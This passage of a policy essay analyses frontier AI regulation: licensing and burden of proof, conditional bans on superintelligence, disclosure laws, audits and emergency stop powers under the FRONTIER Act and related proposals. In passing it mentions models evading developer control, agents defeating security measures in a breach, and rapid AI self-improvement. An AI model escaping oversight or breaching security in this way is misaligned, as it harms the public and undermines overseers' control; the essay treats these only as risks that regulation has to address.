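How well a deadline protects a company from delay depends on what happens if the regulator misses it. Under the 1938 US drug law, a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not reject it within 60 days. The 1962 law gave the agency 180 days and required its approval, so a drug now stays off the market if the agency misses the deadline.

The threshold for approving a model also helps to decide whether a regulator's silence should count as refusal or approval. With the earlier threshold of 0.99%, silence should count as refusal if the regulator puts an unexamined model's probability of danger at 3%, and as approval if the regulator puts it at 0.5%. Refusing a model for a few weeks does less harm than refusing it permanently, which strengthens the case for treating silence as a temporary refusal.

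However, a regulator that can refuse a model by doing nothing has little reason to hurry. The law could let a court order it to decide, or let the company serve a limited group of vetted customers once the deadline has passed. Appeals need deadlines too. If a developer replaces its models every four months and an appeal takes a year, winning is worth little. A technical panel could decide appeals within weeks, leaving the courts to check whether the regulator followed the law and gave adequate reasons.

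Finally, the regulator must be able to withdraw a licence when new evidence appears. American aviation officials grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft in 2024 until inspectors had checked them. *Certified Safe* goes too far in claiming that any regulator with the power to order recalls controls releases in practice and is therefore effectively an approval regulator. Such a regulator must still find the problem and act on it, and it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

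### Firm A applies for permission

If *Certified Safe*'s procedure had been in force when Firm A began work on its model, the firm would have reported that it planned to use 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. A board of officials and independent experts would have examined its application to train the model. The firm would have described the design, the data and the security of the data centres, and forecast the model's abilities at several points during training. Its safeguards would have had to be adequate for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast.

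Suppose Firm A forecast that the model would solve 40–50% of a set of virology problems halfway through training, but it solved 60%. Firm A would have to revise its later forecasts. If they rose far enough, the board could demand better security or halt the training. The firm therefore has a reason to forecast accurately, because it pays for unnecessary safeguards if its forecast is too high and risks a pause if its forecast is too low.

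During training, the firm and the regulator would also agree on the requirements for release and the tests for each. If the main requirement were a risk below 1% over 12 months, as in its safety case, Firm A would plan the uplift study and the attacks on its filters before the model was finished.

Under *Certified Safe*, the firm runs the agreed tests after training while officials check the results. Suppose the tests take three months and the law then gives the regulator 60 days to decide. If the study finds that the model gives novices no real help and the filters hold, the regulator can grant a 12-month licence on the conditions in the firm's safety case. The process takes about five months after training, so Firm A reaches the market before its rival, which is six months behind and also needs a licence. If planning for the tests had begun only after training and taken three months, the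 process would have taken eight months.

If the study is inconclusive again, a regulator applying a reversed burden would refuse the general licence, but could still allow use by vetted hospitals and laboratories. It could instead extend the deadline for more tests, but the law should limit the number of extensions. Otherwise, the regulator could ban the model indefinitely without ever having to defend a refusal. Firm A could appeal because officials had ignored a well-conducted study, but not merely because some experts were more optimistic than others.

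A licence for release does not cover internal use, and *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal deployment among the main enforcement problems. The permission to train could limit internal use and require records of it, but inspectors would have to check those records.

### Proposals for a power to say no

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, draws on American drug regulation to argue for approval at several stages, with the developer responsible for showing that its model is safe. That year, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licences that would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, control of data and incident reporting.

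The senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, is narrower. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and supply the information the department requested. A company that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill requires developers to cooperate before deployment but not to pass the tests, so it mainly imposes a burden of production. If Firm A cooperated fully and its tests remained inconclusive, the bill would not by itself keep the model off the market.

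Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also called for stronger controls, pointing out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that regulators there can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent the release of dangerous ones. Under its proposals, high-risk systems could need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026).

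*Guardrails for Growth*, a Commons committee report, recommends a new regulator that could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the AI Security Institute would give them technical evidence. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims, which would shift part of the burden of proof to them. But unless Parliament also required permission before deployment, a company that had submitted its evidence could go ahead if the regulator did nothing.

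Dario Amodei's essay of November 2026 takes a similar approach. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a government body or an approved third party would test and audit frontier models. Authorities could use a defined procedure to block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also stop a company whose safety and security measures did not match its model's capabilities.

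Amodei also proposes that, after a large advance in capability, a developer be required to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor. The regulator could extend the wait. This is meant to prevent AI systems from improving themselves in a rapid cycle without human involvement. If each generation depended on the one before, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however fast the rest of the work became. The rule would have less effect on a developer that took a year to build each model. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research.

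The table shows what each approach would mean for Firm A if the regulator did nothing.

| Approach | What Firm A must do | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| *Guardrails for Growth* | Substantiate its safety claims, if its system is designated high-risk | It can release the model |
| Amodei's principles | Assess the risks, submit to tests and audits, and wait before using the model to build the next | It can release the model |
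| Risk Evaluation Act | Take part in federal testing | It can release the model if it has cooperated |
| *Certified Safe* | Obtain permission to train and again to release | It can do neither |

### Pre-approval in China and the United States

China already has a form of pre-approval for generative AI services. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The process is formally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the administration to accept it before launching. By spring 2025, more than 300 services had completed the process.

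A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets numerical pass marks. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% cap limits excessive caution, and licensing proposals elsewhere often have no such limit.

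The Chinese system is good evidence that a government can process hundreds of applications, but not that a regulator can judge catastrophic risk. Many of the 31 risks concern political or otherwise forbidden content, and officials know which answers they want. A model could also pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which would be far too many if each gave real help with a weapon. The rules do not cover models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public.

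The United States has something like pre-approval without a licensing law. According to a Cato Institute article, a White House order set up voluntary evaluations in 2026 and stated that they were not a licensing scheme. After Anthropic decided to expand access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic could not block only those users, so it shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later with tighter safeguards, after private negotiations. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

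The Cato Institute calls this "a licensing system in disguise" and in some ways worse than a formal one. The government published no standard for a safe model and no expert evaluation to support its decision, and the companies had no clear route of appeal. Cato's comparison deserves some weight because Cato is a libertarian organisation that opposes formal licensing too. It suggests that a government may block models without a licensing law by using powers designed for other purposes.

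### Bans that lift on proof of safety

A conditional ban forbids an activity for everyone until certain conditions are met. The best-known example is the Superintelligence Statement, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the signatories.

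Under a licensing law, a company can obtain permission by making a good case for its own model. No company could lift the prohibition in the Superintelligence Statement that way, because both conditions depend on other people's opinions. Companies would also have less incentive to do safety research under a general ban, because a discovery that helped to lift it would benefit all of them, whereas a licensed developer that solves a safety problem gains an advantage over its rivals. Governments would therefore probably have to pay for much of the research.

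A condition of broad scientific consensus needs definitions of both "broad" and "scientific". If a law required agreement from 90 of 100 experts, 11 who believed that no test could expose a deceptive superintelligence could keep the ban in place permanently. If it required a bare majority, the ban could end while 49 experts still thought the system might kill everyone. Much of the relevant expertise is in companies that want to build the technology, so a panel that excluded their employees would lose knowledge, and one that included them would be less independent.

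More evidence might not produce agreement either, since months of argument changed few minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. A government could make agreement more likely by asking the panel in advance which results would persuade it, such as a method that reliably detects deception in weaker systems after independent teams have tried to defeat it. Even then, whether a superintelligence "will be" built safely depends partly on the competence and honesty of whoever builds it, which no experiment on weaker systems can settle.

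Public support is easier to measure, but the result also depends on how the question is asked. Anderljung and colleagues cite two American surveys on requiring government approval for AI, which found 52% and 70% in favour. A vote in a legislature or a referendum would be clearer than a poll. But a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger people everywhere, and most of them would have no vote in the country that lifted its ban.

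A ban on superintelligence also has to specify what developers may not do today, because a company cannot be certain before a training run whether the run will produce a superintelligent system. The law would need a limit that applies earlier, such as a maximum amount of computation or a set of warning signs, and that limit would also prohibit some harmless systems.

British politicians have begun to consider bans of this kind. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the committee recommended in September 2026 that a new law prohibit certain uses of AI and the development of very powerful systems such as superintelligence. The prohibited uses would be specified in detail after a public consultation. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in Parliament, one of a series of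 private members' bills, which rarely become law without the government's support.

Amodei rejects a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states and leave only the other two arguments.

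Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Under that commitment, development continues until someone shows the company that it cannot be safe. The Superintelligence Statement reverses the burden of proof by halting development until it is shown to be safe. Halting by default is easier to defend for a system that might permanently escape human control, provided that other countries do the same. Firm A's model is not a superintelligence, so the ban would not apply to it, and the government would still need a procedure for deciding on its release.

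### Does the drug model fit?

Many of these proposals borrow from drug regulation, but Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying it would work. A drug regulator knows what the product is, which company is responsible for it, and largely what can go wrong. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate its probability. Frontier AI has no comparable record. Testers who try to provoke bad behaviour can look only for problems they have imagined. Regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had the same weakness, since none included a large enough fall in house prices.

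Supervising licence conditions after approval is another problem. A study of drugs approved in 2008 found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later. If Firm A's licence depended on continued monitoring, officials would need to check that it was taking place. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, who receive detailed figures from the banks every quarter. A handful of AI developers would need far fewer inspectors, but the comparison suggests how much information close supervision requires.

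Carpenter and Ezell stress that they have not shown licensing to be impossible. Large training runs are visible to the companies that supply the computing power, and the expense keeps the number of developers small. Tests may also improve, as they did for drugs. Their objections apply more strongly to a release licence that depends on a precise estimate of risk than to a training licence that depends on secure storage and containment, which inspectors can examine directly.

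In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and co-authors examine licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing. They warn that such rules may poorly match the harms that prompted them, conflict with other public aims, and demand more than the available tests and agencies can deliver. A legislature can partly address these problems by licensing only activities for which it can name the harm and the evidence it wants. Many of AI's other harms, such as discrimination, would then need different laws.

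Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* in April 2026, after Anthropic had held back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. He thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. He would instead have companies disclose more about the most serious risks, and have private organisations check their safety claims.

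A narrow licence addresses the worry about variety well. An agency that considers only mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control does not have to judge AI tutors or hiring software. But the same model may be used for all of these, so refusing it a licence on one ground also keeps it out of AI tutors. Ball's worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. Published standards, written reasons, deadlines and appeals would make it harder, but not impossible, for officials to punish a company for political reasons. The Fable episode shows that this danger also exists without a licensing agency, and that companies then have fewer protections.

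### Who gains from a licence?

Critics also argue that licences protect the companies that already dominate the market. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that large firms can pay for lawyers and compliance staff and survive a delay, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. If tests and paperwork cost $15 million, for example, they add 3% to a $500 million training budget but 30% to a $50 million one.

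A high compute threshold protects small developers at first, because a typical start-up cannot afford such a large training run. The protection weakens if legislators lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations, which could cover the cost of tests but not the sales lost while waiting for approval. Subsidies would not solve the main problem for open-weight developers, who cannot promise to withdraw a model after releasing it. A strict licence could stop them from releasing their most capable models, which are often the main competition for the largest companies. That loss of competition may be justified if the models are dangerous enough.

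Large companies can also influence the regulator, especially when they employ most of the people who understand the technology. Anderljung and colleagues recommend rotating officials between posts, making them wait before they can work for the companies they regulated, and relying on independent experts. Some executives have asked for licensing, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who told the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported it. He may have been worried about the risks, or he may have expected licences to keep competitors out.

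Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval regulation may work best when an industry has only a few firms, because officials can then watch all of them. Licensing could help keep the number small, which would make the regulator's work easier but give customers less choice. A legislature can counter this by publishing the tests, letting any company use evidence that others have submitted about the same kind of safeguard, and recording how long small and large applicants wait. If small applicants wait longer or fail more often than large ones with similar models, legislators will have evidence that the licence is protecting incumbents as well as the public.

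## Disclosure, audits and emergency stop powers

American legislators have mostly avoided licensing frontier models. Under the laws they have passed, a developer may train and release a model without permission, but it must publish how it manages catastrophic risk and report what its tests found. Newer proposals would add outside checks and let the government stop a model in an emergency, though it would have to justify doing so. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, is named for this approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and public bodies check their claims.

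The approach splits the burden of proof. Developers have the burden of production, because they break the law if they supply no evidence. The government has the burden of persuasion, so a model stays in use if the evidence is inconclusive. Developers' better information justifies only this split, since it is a stronger reason to give them the burden of production than the burden of persuasion.

### Disclosure laws in the United States and Europe

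California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and a report on each model they release. According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier version, the bill set no particular standards for the plans. A company could therefore comply by accurately describing weak safeguards. Developers must also report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. But LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that state laws do not specify what evidence developers must keep afterwards. After an incident like the Hugging Face breach, investigators would need records of what each agent did, and an incident report is a poor substitute.

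Singer and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this, but it bears the burden of proving that its model is an exception. Unless it succeeds, it must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents, but it does not need a licence. The European Commission can later demand stronger safeguards, or have the model restricted or withdrawn.

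Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter recognises the "important role" of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. However, the chapter applies the principle only to identifying risks, where developers should consider trends in research and adoption. This affects what they infer from the evidence, but not whether they may release a model. Under the Code's strictest commitment, which does not mention precaution, signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This formally reverses the burden of proof, but each company sets and applies its own criteria.

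### What the FRONTIER Act asks of developers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would create national rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it, including any assessments of catastrophic risk, no later than its release. Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and earned more than $50 million, would also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each quarter, they would send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use.

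These companies would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks, so a company with a lax framework could pass. The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. This organization, a private evaluator licensed by the government, would report at least every six months and cover internal use as well as release.

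The bill treats safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is essentially Firm A's break-even test. It sets no fixed limit on risk, so Peterson's theorem is no objection to it, but it requires a single estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The two ways of averaging the experts' extreme estimates gave 2.55% and about 0.7%. With a break-even probability of 1%, Firm A could choose the second average and conclude that its safeguards were adequate.

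The verification organization might choose the first average and recommend stronger filters. Firm A would have 14 days to describe its response, and the organization would have another seven to give its opinion of that response. The Commerce Department would receive the organization's report and opinion. The bill penalizes failures to hire the organization, give it access or file the reports, but not the release of a model with inadequate safeguards. The department might be able to require some corrections through its regulations.

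In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports federal safeguards for AI, objects that the bill lets companies weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a dangerous model and decide whether to release it. ARI complains that these companies have a strong incentive to release.

The incentive can be large. Suppose release is worth $10 billion, all of which goes to Firm A, and a catastrophe would cost the public $1 trillion. Firm A can lose no more than its own value, say $100 billion. The break-even probability is then 1% for the public but 10% for Firm A. Firm A would therefore gain from release on every expert's estimate. ARI acknowledges that the government could halt deployment under the bill. But the government would then have to overrule a decision the company had already made.

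ARI also objects that the bill would override state laws immediately, while a market for private evaluators would take years to develop. The bill's timetable supports this. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable evaluator received its licence, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one. The whole process could take 18 months even if the department licensed an evaluator on the day it finished the rules. The restriction on state laws has no such delay, but it covers only "new substantive obligations", so lawyers could argue about whether SB 53 would survive.

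In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors present the bill's narrow scope as an advantage, arguing that the bill would spare start-ups and replace a patchwork of state rules with a single standard. The scope would probably become even narrower over time. The department could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Firm A used 3 × 10^26. If the computation needed for the same ability fell by two-thirds a year, another company could match Firm A's model a year later without crossing the threshold, and even the emergency powers would not apply to the new model.

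### Can an auditor afford to fail its client?

A verification organization would have only a few potential clients. If five developers paid it equal fees, losing one would cost it a fifth of its income. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters.

The FRONTIER Act partly counters this pressure because an organization would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This would give it a reason to report its doubts. But the government would usually discover such a mistake only after something had gone wrong, whereas an unhappy client could leave at once. The organization would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe,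 except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Claimants would have to prove such misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence".

A panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom of California suggested in November 2026 that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies. This would prevent developers from choosing lenient evaluators, although evaluators would still depend on the developers' staff for explanations and access. California had already passed laws in September to register AI auditors and set up a framework for verification organizations, but the panel would make independent verification compulsory.

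### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Under a two-stage procedure, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. Normally the developer would first get a chance to respond and correct the problem, but the Secretary could skip this if there was no time. The order would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. No court could review it before the Secretary issued a final order, unless a developer challenged the law itself as unconstitutional.

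The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. The government would therefore bear the burden of persuasion, but the bill does not define "adequate", and the Secretary or an officer chosen by the Secretary would run the hearing.

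A final order would require a written finding with reasons. It would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time. A federal court could overturn it if it was "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful, so judges would ask whether the decision was reasonable, not whether they agreed with it.

If Firm A received a provisional order and then a final one, it could be off the market for up to 135 days, long enough for a three-month uplift study. If the study was inconclusive, the Secretary could renew the order only by again finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Under a licensing law, by contrast, an inconclusive study would leave Firm A without permission however long the process lasted. A developer could ask the Secretary to lift an order early and would get an answer within 14 days. The bill does not specify who has the burden of proof on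 such a request, but in practice the developer would have to offer new evidence.

The low standard of proof could make this a fairly cautious system. Although Firm A's tests are inconclusive, one well-qualified expert's estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe might count as adequate evidence of a serious risk. The Secretary would not have to show that the risk outweighed the benefits, because the definition of an emergency refers only to the risk.

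The penalties for disobeying an order are also large enough to matter. A company would owe up to $10 million a day, or about $900 million over three months, which is more than the $500 million an early release was worth in the earlier example. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

### Anthropic's draft bill and California's proposals

Anthropic has proposed that the government would have to convince a judge before a model could be suspended. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report from October 2026 on the company's draft. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage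 or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and justifies the order later, so a mistaken order costs the developer sales. The model stays available under Anthropic's draft while a judge considers the request, so a delay could leave the public unprotected. The difference matters most if a company is about to publish a model's weights, because the judge's decision could come too late. But a judge is better placed than a cabinet member to resist political pressure to punish a company. A legislature could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary stop a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

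Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making itself harder to stop, and it also has direct experience of being stopped by the government.

California's proposals go further. Newsom asked for advice in September through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI and agents that had defeated companies' security measures. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendations published on 18 November. Under these, the state would set minimum safety standards, and independent organizations would verify developers' work during training, development and deployment. Officials could order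 an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

Under the California proposal described in Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the developer would first be responsible for containing a dangerous model. The state would step in if the risk was grave and the developer could not or would not act, and its order would remain in force during any court challenge. Developers would also have to plan with their cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and cut off access, and independent experts would test these plans regularly. The testing may be as valuable as the legal power, since a shutdown order accomplishes little if nobody has checked that the company can carry it out.

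The panel's recommendations are not yet law, and the governor's announcement does not specify what happens to a model that fails verification. Requiring an evaluator's approval before training could start would be a form of pre-approval. If the evaluator could only report its concerns, the developer would still decide whether to release the model, as it does under the FRONTIER Act.

| Law or proposal | Stage covered | Who must show what | To whom | If the evidence is inconclusive |
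|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Release, and incidents | The developer: how it manages catastrophic risk | The public and state officials | It may release the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Development, release and use | The developer: that it has found the systemic risks acceptable | The European Commission | It should not proceed, but it makes the judgment itself |
| FRONTIER Act: routine duties | Development, internal use and release | The developer: its safeguards and test results | The public, evaluators and the Commerce Department | It may release the model |
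| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Development, internal use and release | The Secretary: adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing officer or the Secretary, then a court if challenged | The order should end, after up to 45 days |
| Anthropic's draft | Release and use | The Commerce Department: a foreseeable, imminent risk | A federal judge | The model stays available |
| California's panel | Training, development and deployment | The developer: that it meets state standards and can shut the model down. The state: an emergency | Independent evaluators. The courts, if the developer challenges an order | Left open for verification; a shutdown order stands during a challenge |

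### When is a catastrophic risk imminent?

Both federal proposals allow the government to stop a model only if the risk is imminent, which in ordinary language means about to happen. Suppose Firm A publishes its weights in January. Someone removes the safeguards in February, then spends ten months obtaining materials and learning to use them. The attack does not become imminent in the ordinary sense until about December, when Firm A has nothing left to suspend. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind Firm A, its affiliates and successors, and anyone knowingly acting in concert with them, but not a stranger who had downloaded the weights in January.

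If "imminent" has this meaning, the government could almost never prove its case before an irreversible release, except for harms that follow within days, such as a cyberattack that someone has already prepared. For biological weapons, the government could prove its case only when stopping the developer would no longer help.

The bill's definition allows a broader reading. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to large-scale harm. Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending but allows the harm to be far off. If publishing the weights would immediately create a material chance of an attack the following year, the Secretary could act the day before publication. But "imminent" would then exclude very little, because any catastrophic risk from a model already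 in use is present. Courts generally avoid readings that make a word in a statute redundant.

Even on the broader reading, the Secretary would need evidence of a material risk, and the bill does not define "material". Such evidence can exist before release, since an uplift study can show that a model helps novices and hired testers can show that its filters fail. Firm A's results are inconclusive, but the lowest expert estimate of its risk is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Three justices in the Benzene case thought a reasonable person might well consider a 1-in-1,000 chance of death significant, and Firm A's model would put far more people at risk. The Secretary could therefore plausibly stop Firm A, but only on the broader reading.

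Congress could remove the ambiguity by defining a risk as imminent when the last good chance to prevent the harm is about to pass. If Firm A offers its model through an interface, it can still withdraw the model next month, so the government can often wait for better evidence. If Firm A plans to publish the weights, the last good chance comes just before publication.

This definition would work only if the government knew about the release in advance. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could publish its risk report and the weights together. Requiring thirty days' notice would give the Secretary time to issue a provisional order. It would delay every release of weights slightly, but a developer could go ahead if the Secretary did nothing, so the requirement would be much lighter than a licence.

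Notice would not help with accidents such as the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI did not link to its own agents until a week after the attack ended. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI made the link, the report would have been due ten days after the attack ended. An emergency order could have prevented a repeat, but only better containment and monitoring inside OpenAI could have prevented or interrupted the first attack.

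### The suspension of June 2026

The government has already stopped a frontier developer's models without any of these laws. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to shut down its Fable and Mythos models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA.

The episode shows that a government can quickly stop a model whose weights are on the developer's computers, and can just as quickly allow it to restart. If Anthropic had published the weights, export controls could not have removed the copies. The order barred only foreign nationals, but the shutdown was much broader because the company could not block only those users. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model for particular groups or uses, but this power will be of little use unless developers build the means to apply such restrictions in advance.

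The government published neither a standard nor an expert evaluation, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the suspension was a sensible precaution or a wrongful refusal. The tighter safeguards on Fable when it returned may have been necessary, or Anthropic may have accepted them because every day offline cost it money. A developer under this pressure in effect bears the burden of persuasion, regardless of where the law places it.

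The FRONTIER Act would improve on this, though less than its long list of procedures suggests. Anthropic would have received a statement of the reasons, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. But a hearing decision could take up to 40 days from the start of a provisional order, so a three-week suspension might end before the company received a decision. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might never see the reasons for a provisional order that lapsed.

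The bill would also bar federal officials from using other laws to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue if they did. Officials might be able to avoid the ban by giving a different reason, such as justifying export controls by the need to keep a technology from foreign rivals. They could also argue that the catastrophe they feared was not imminent. On a narrow reading of "imminent", the government would have to follow the bill's procedures to stop an immediate danger but could use its older powers, with fewer safeguards for the developer, against a more distant one.

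According to Politico, Anthropic's draft goes further by prohibiting any other federal department or official from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. That would close the loophole but make the court procedure the only federal means of stopping a model. If judges required proof that harm was about to happen, the government could not stop Firm A from publishing its weights.
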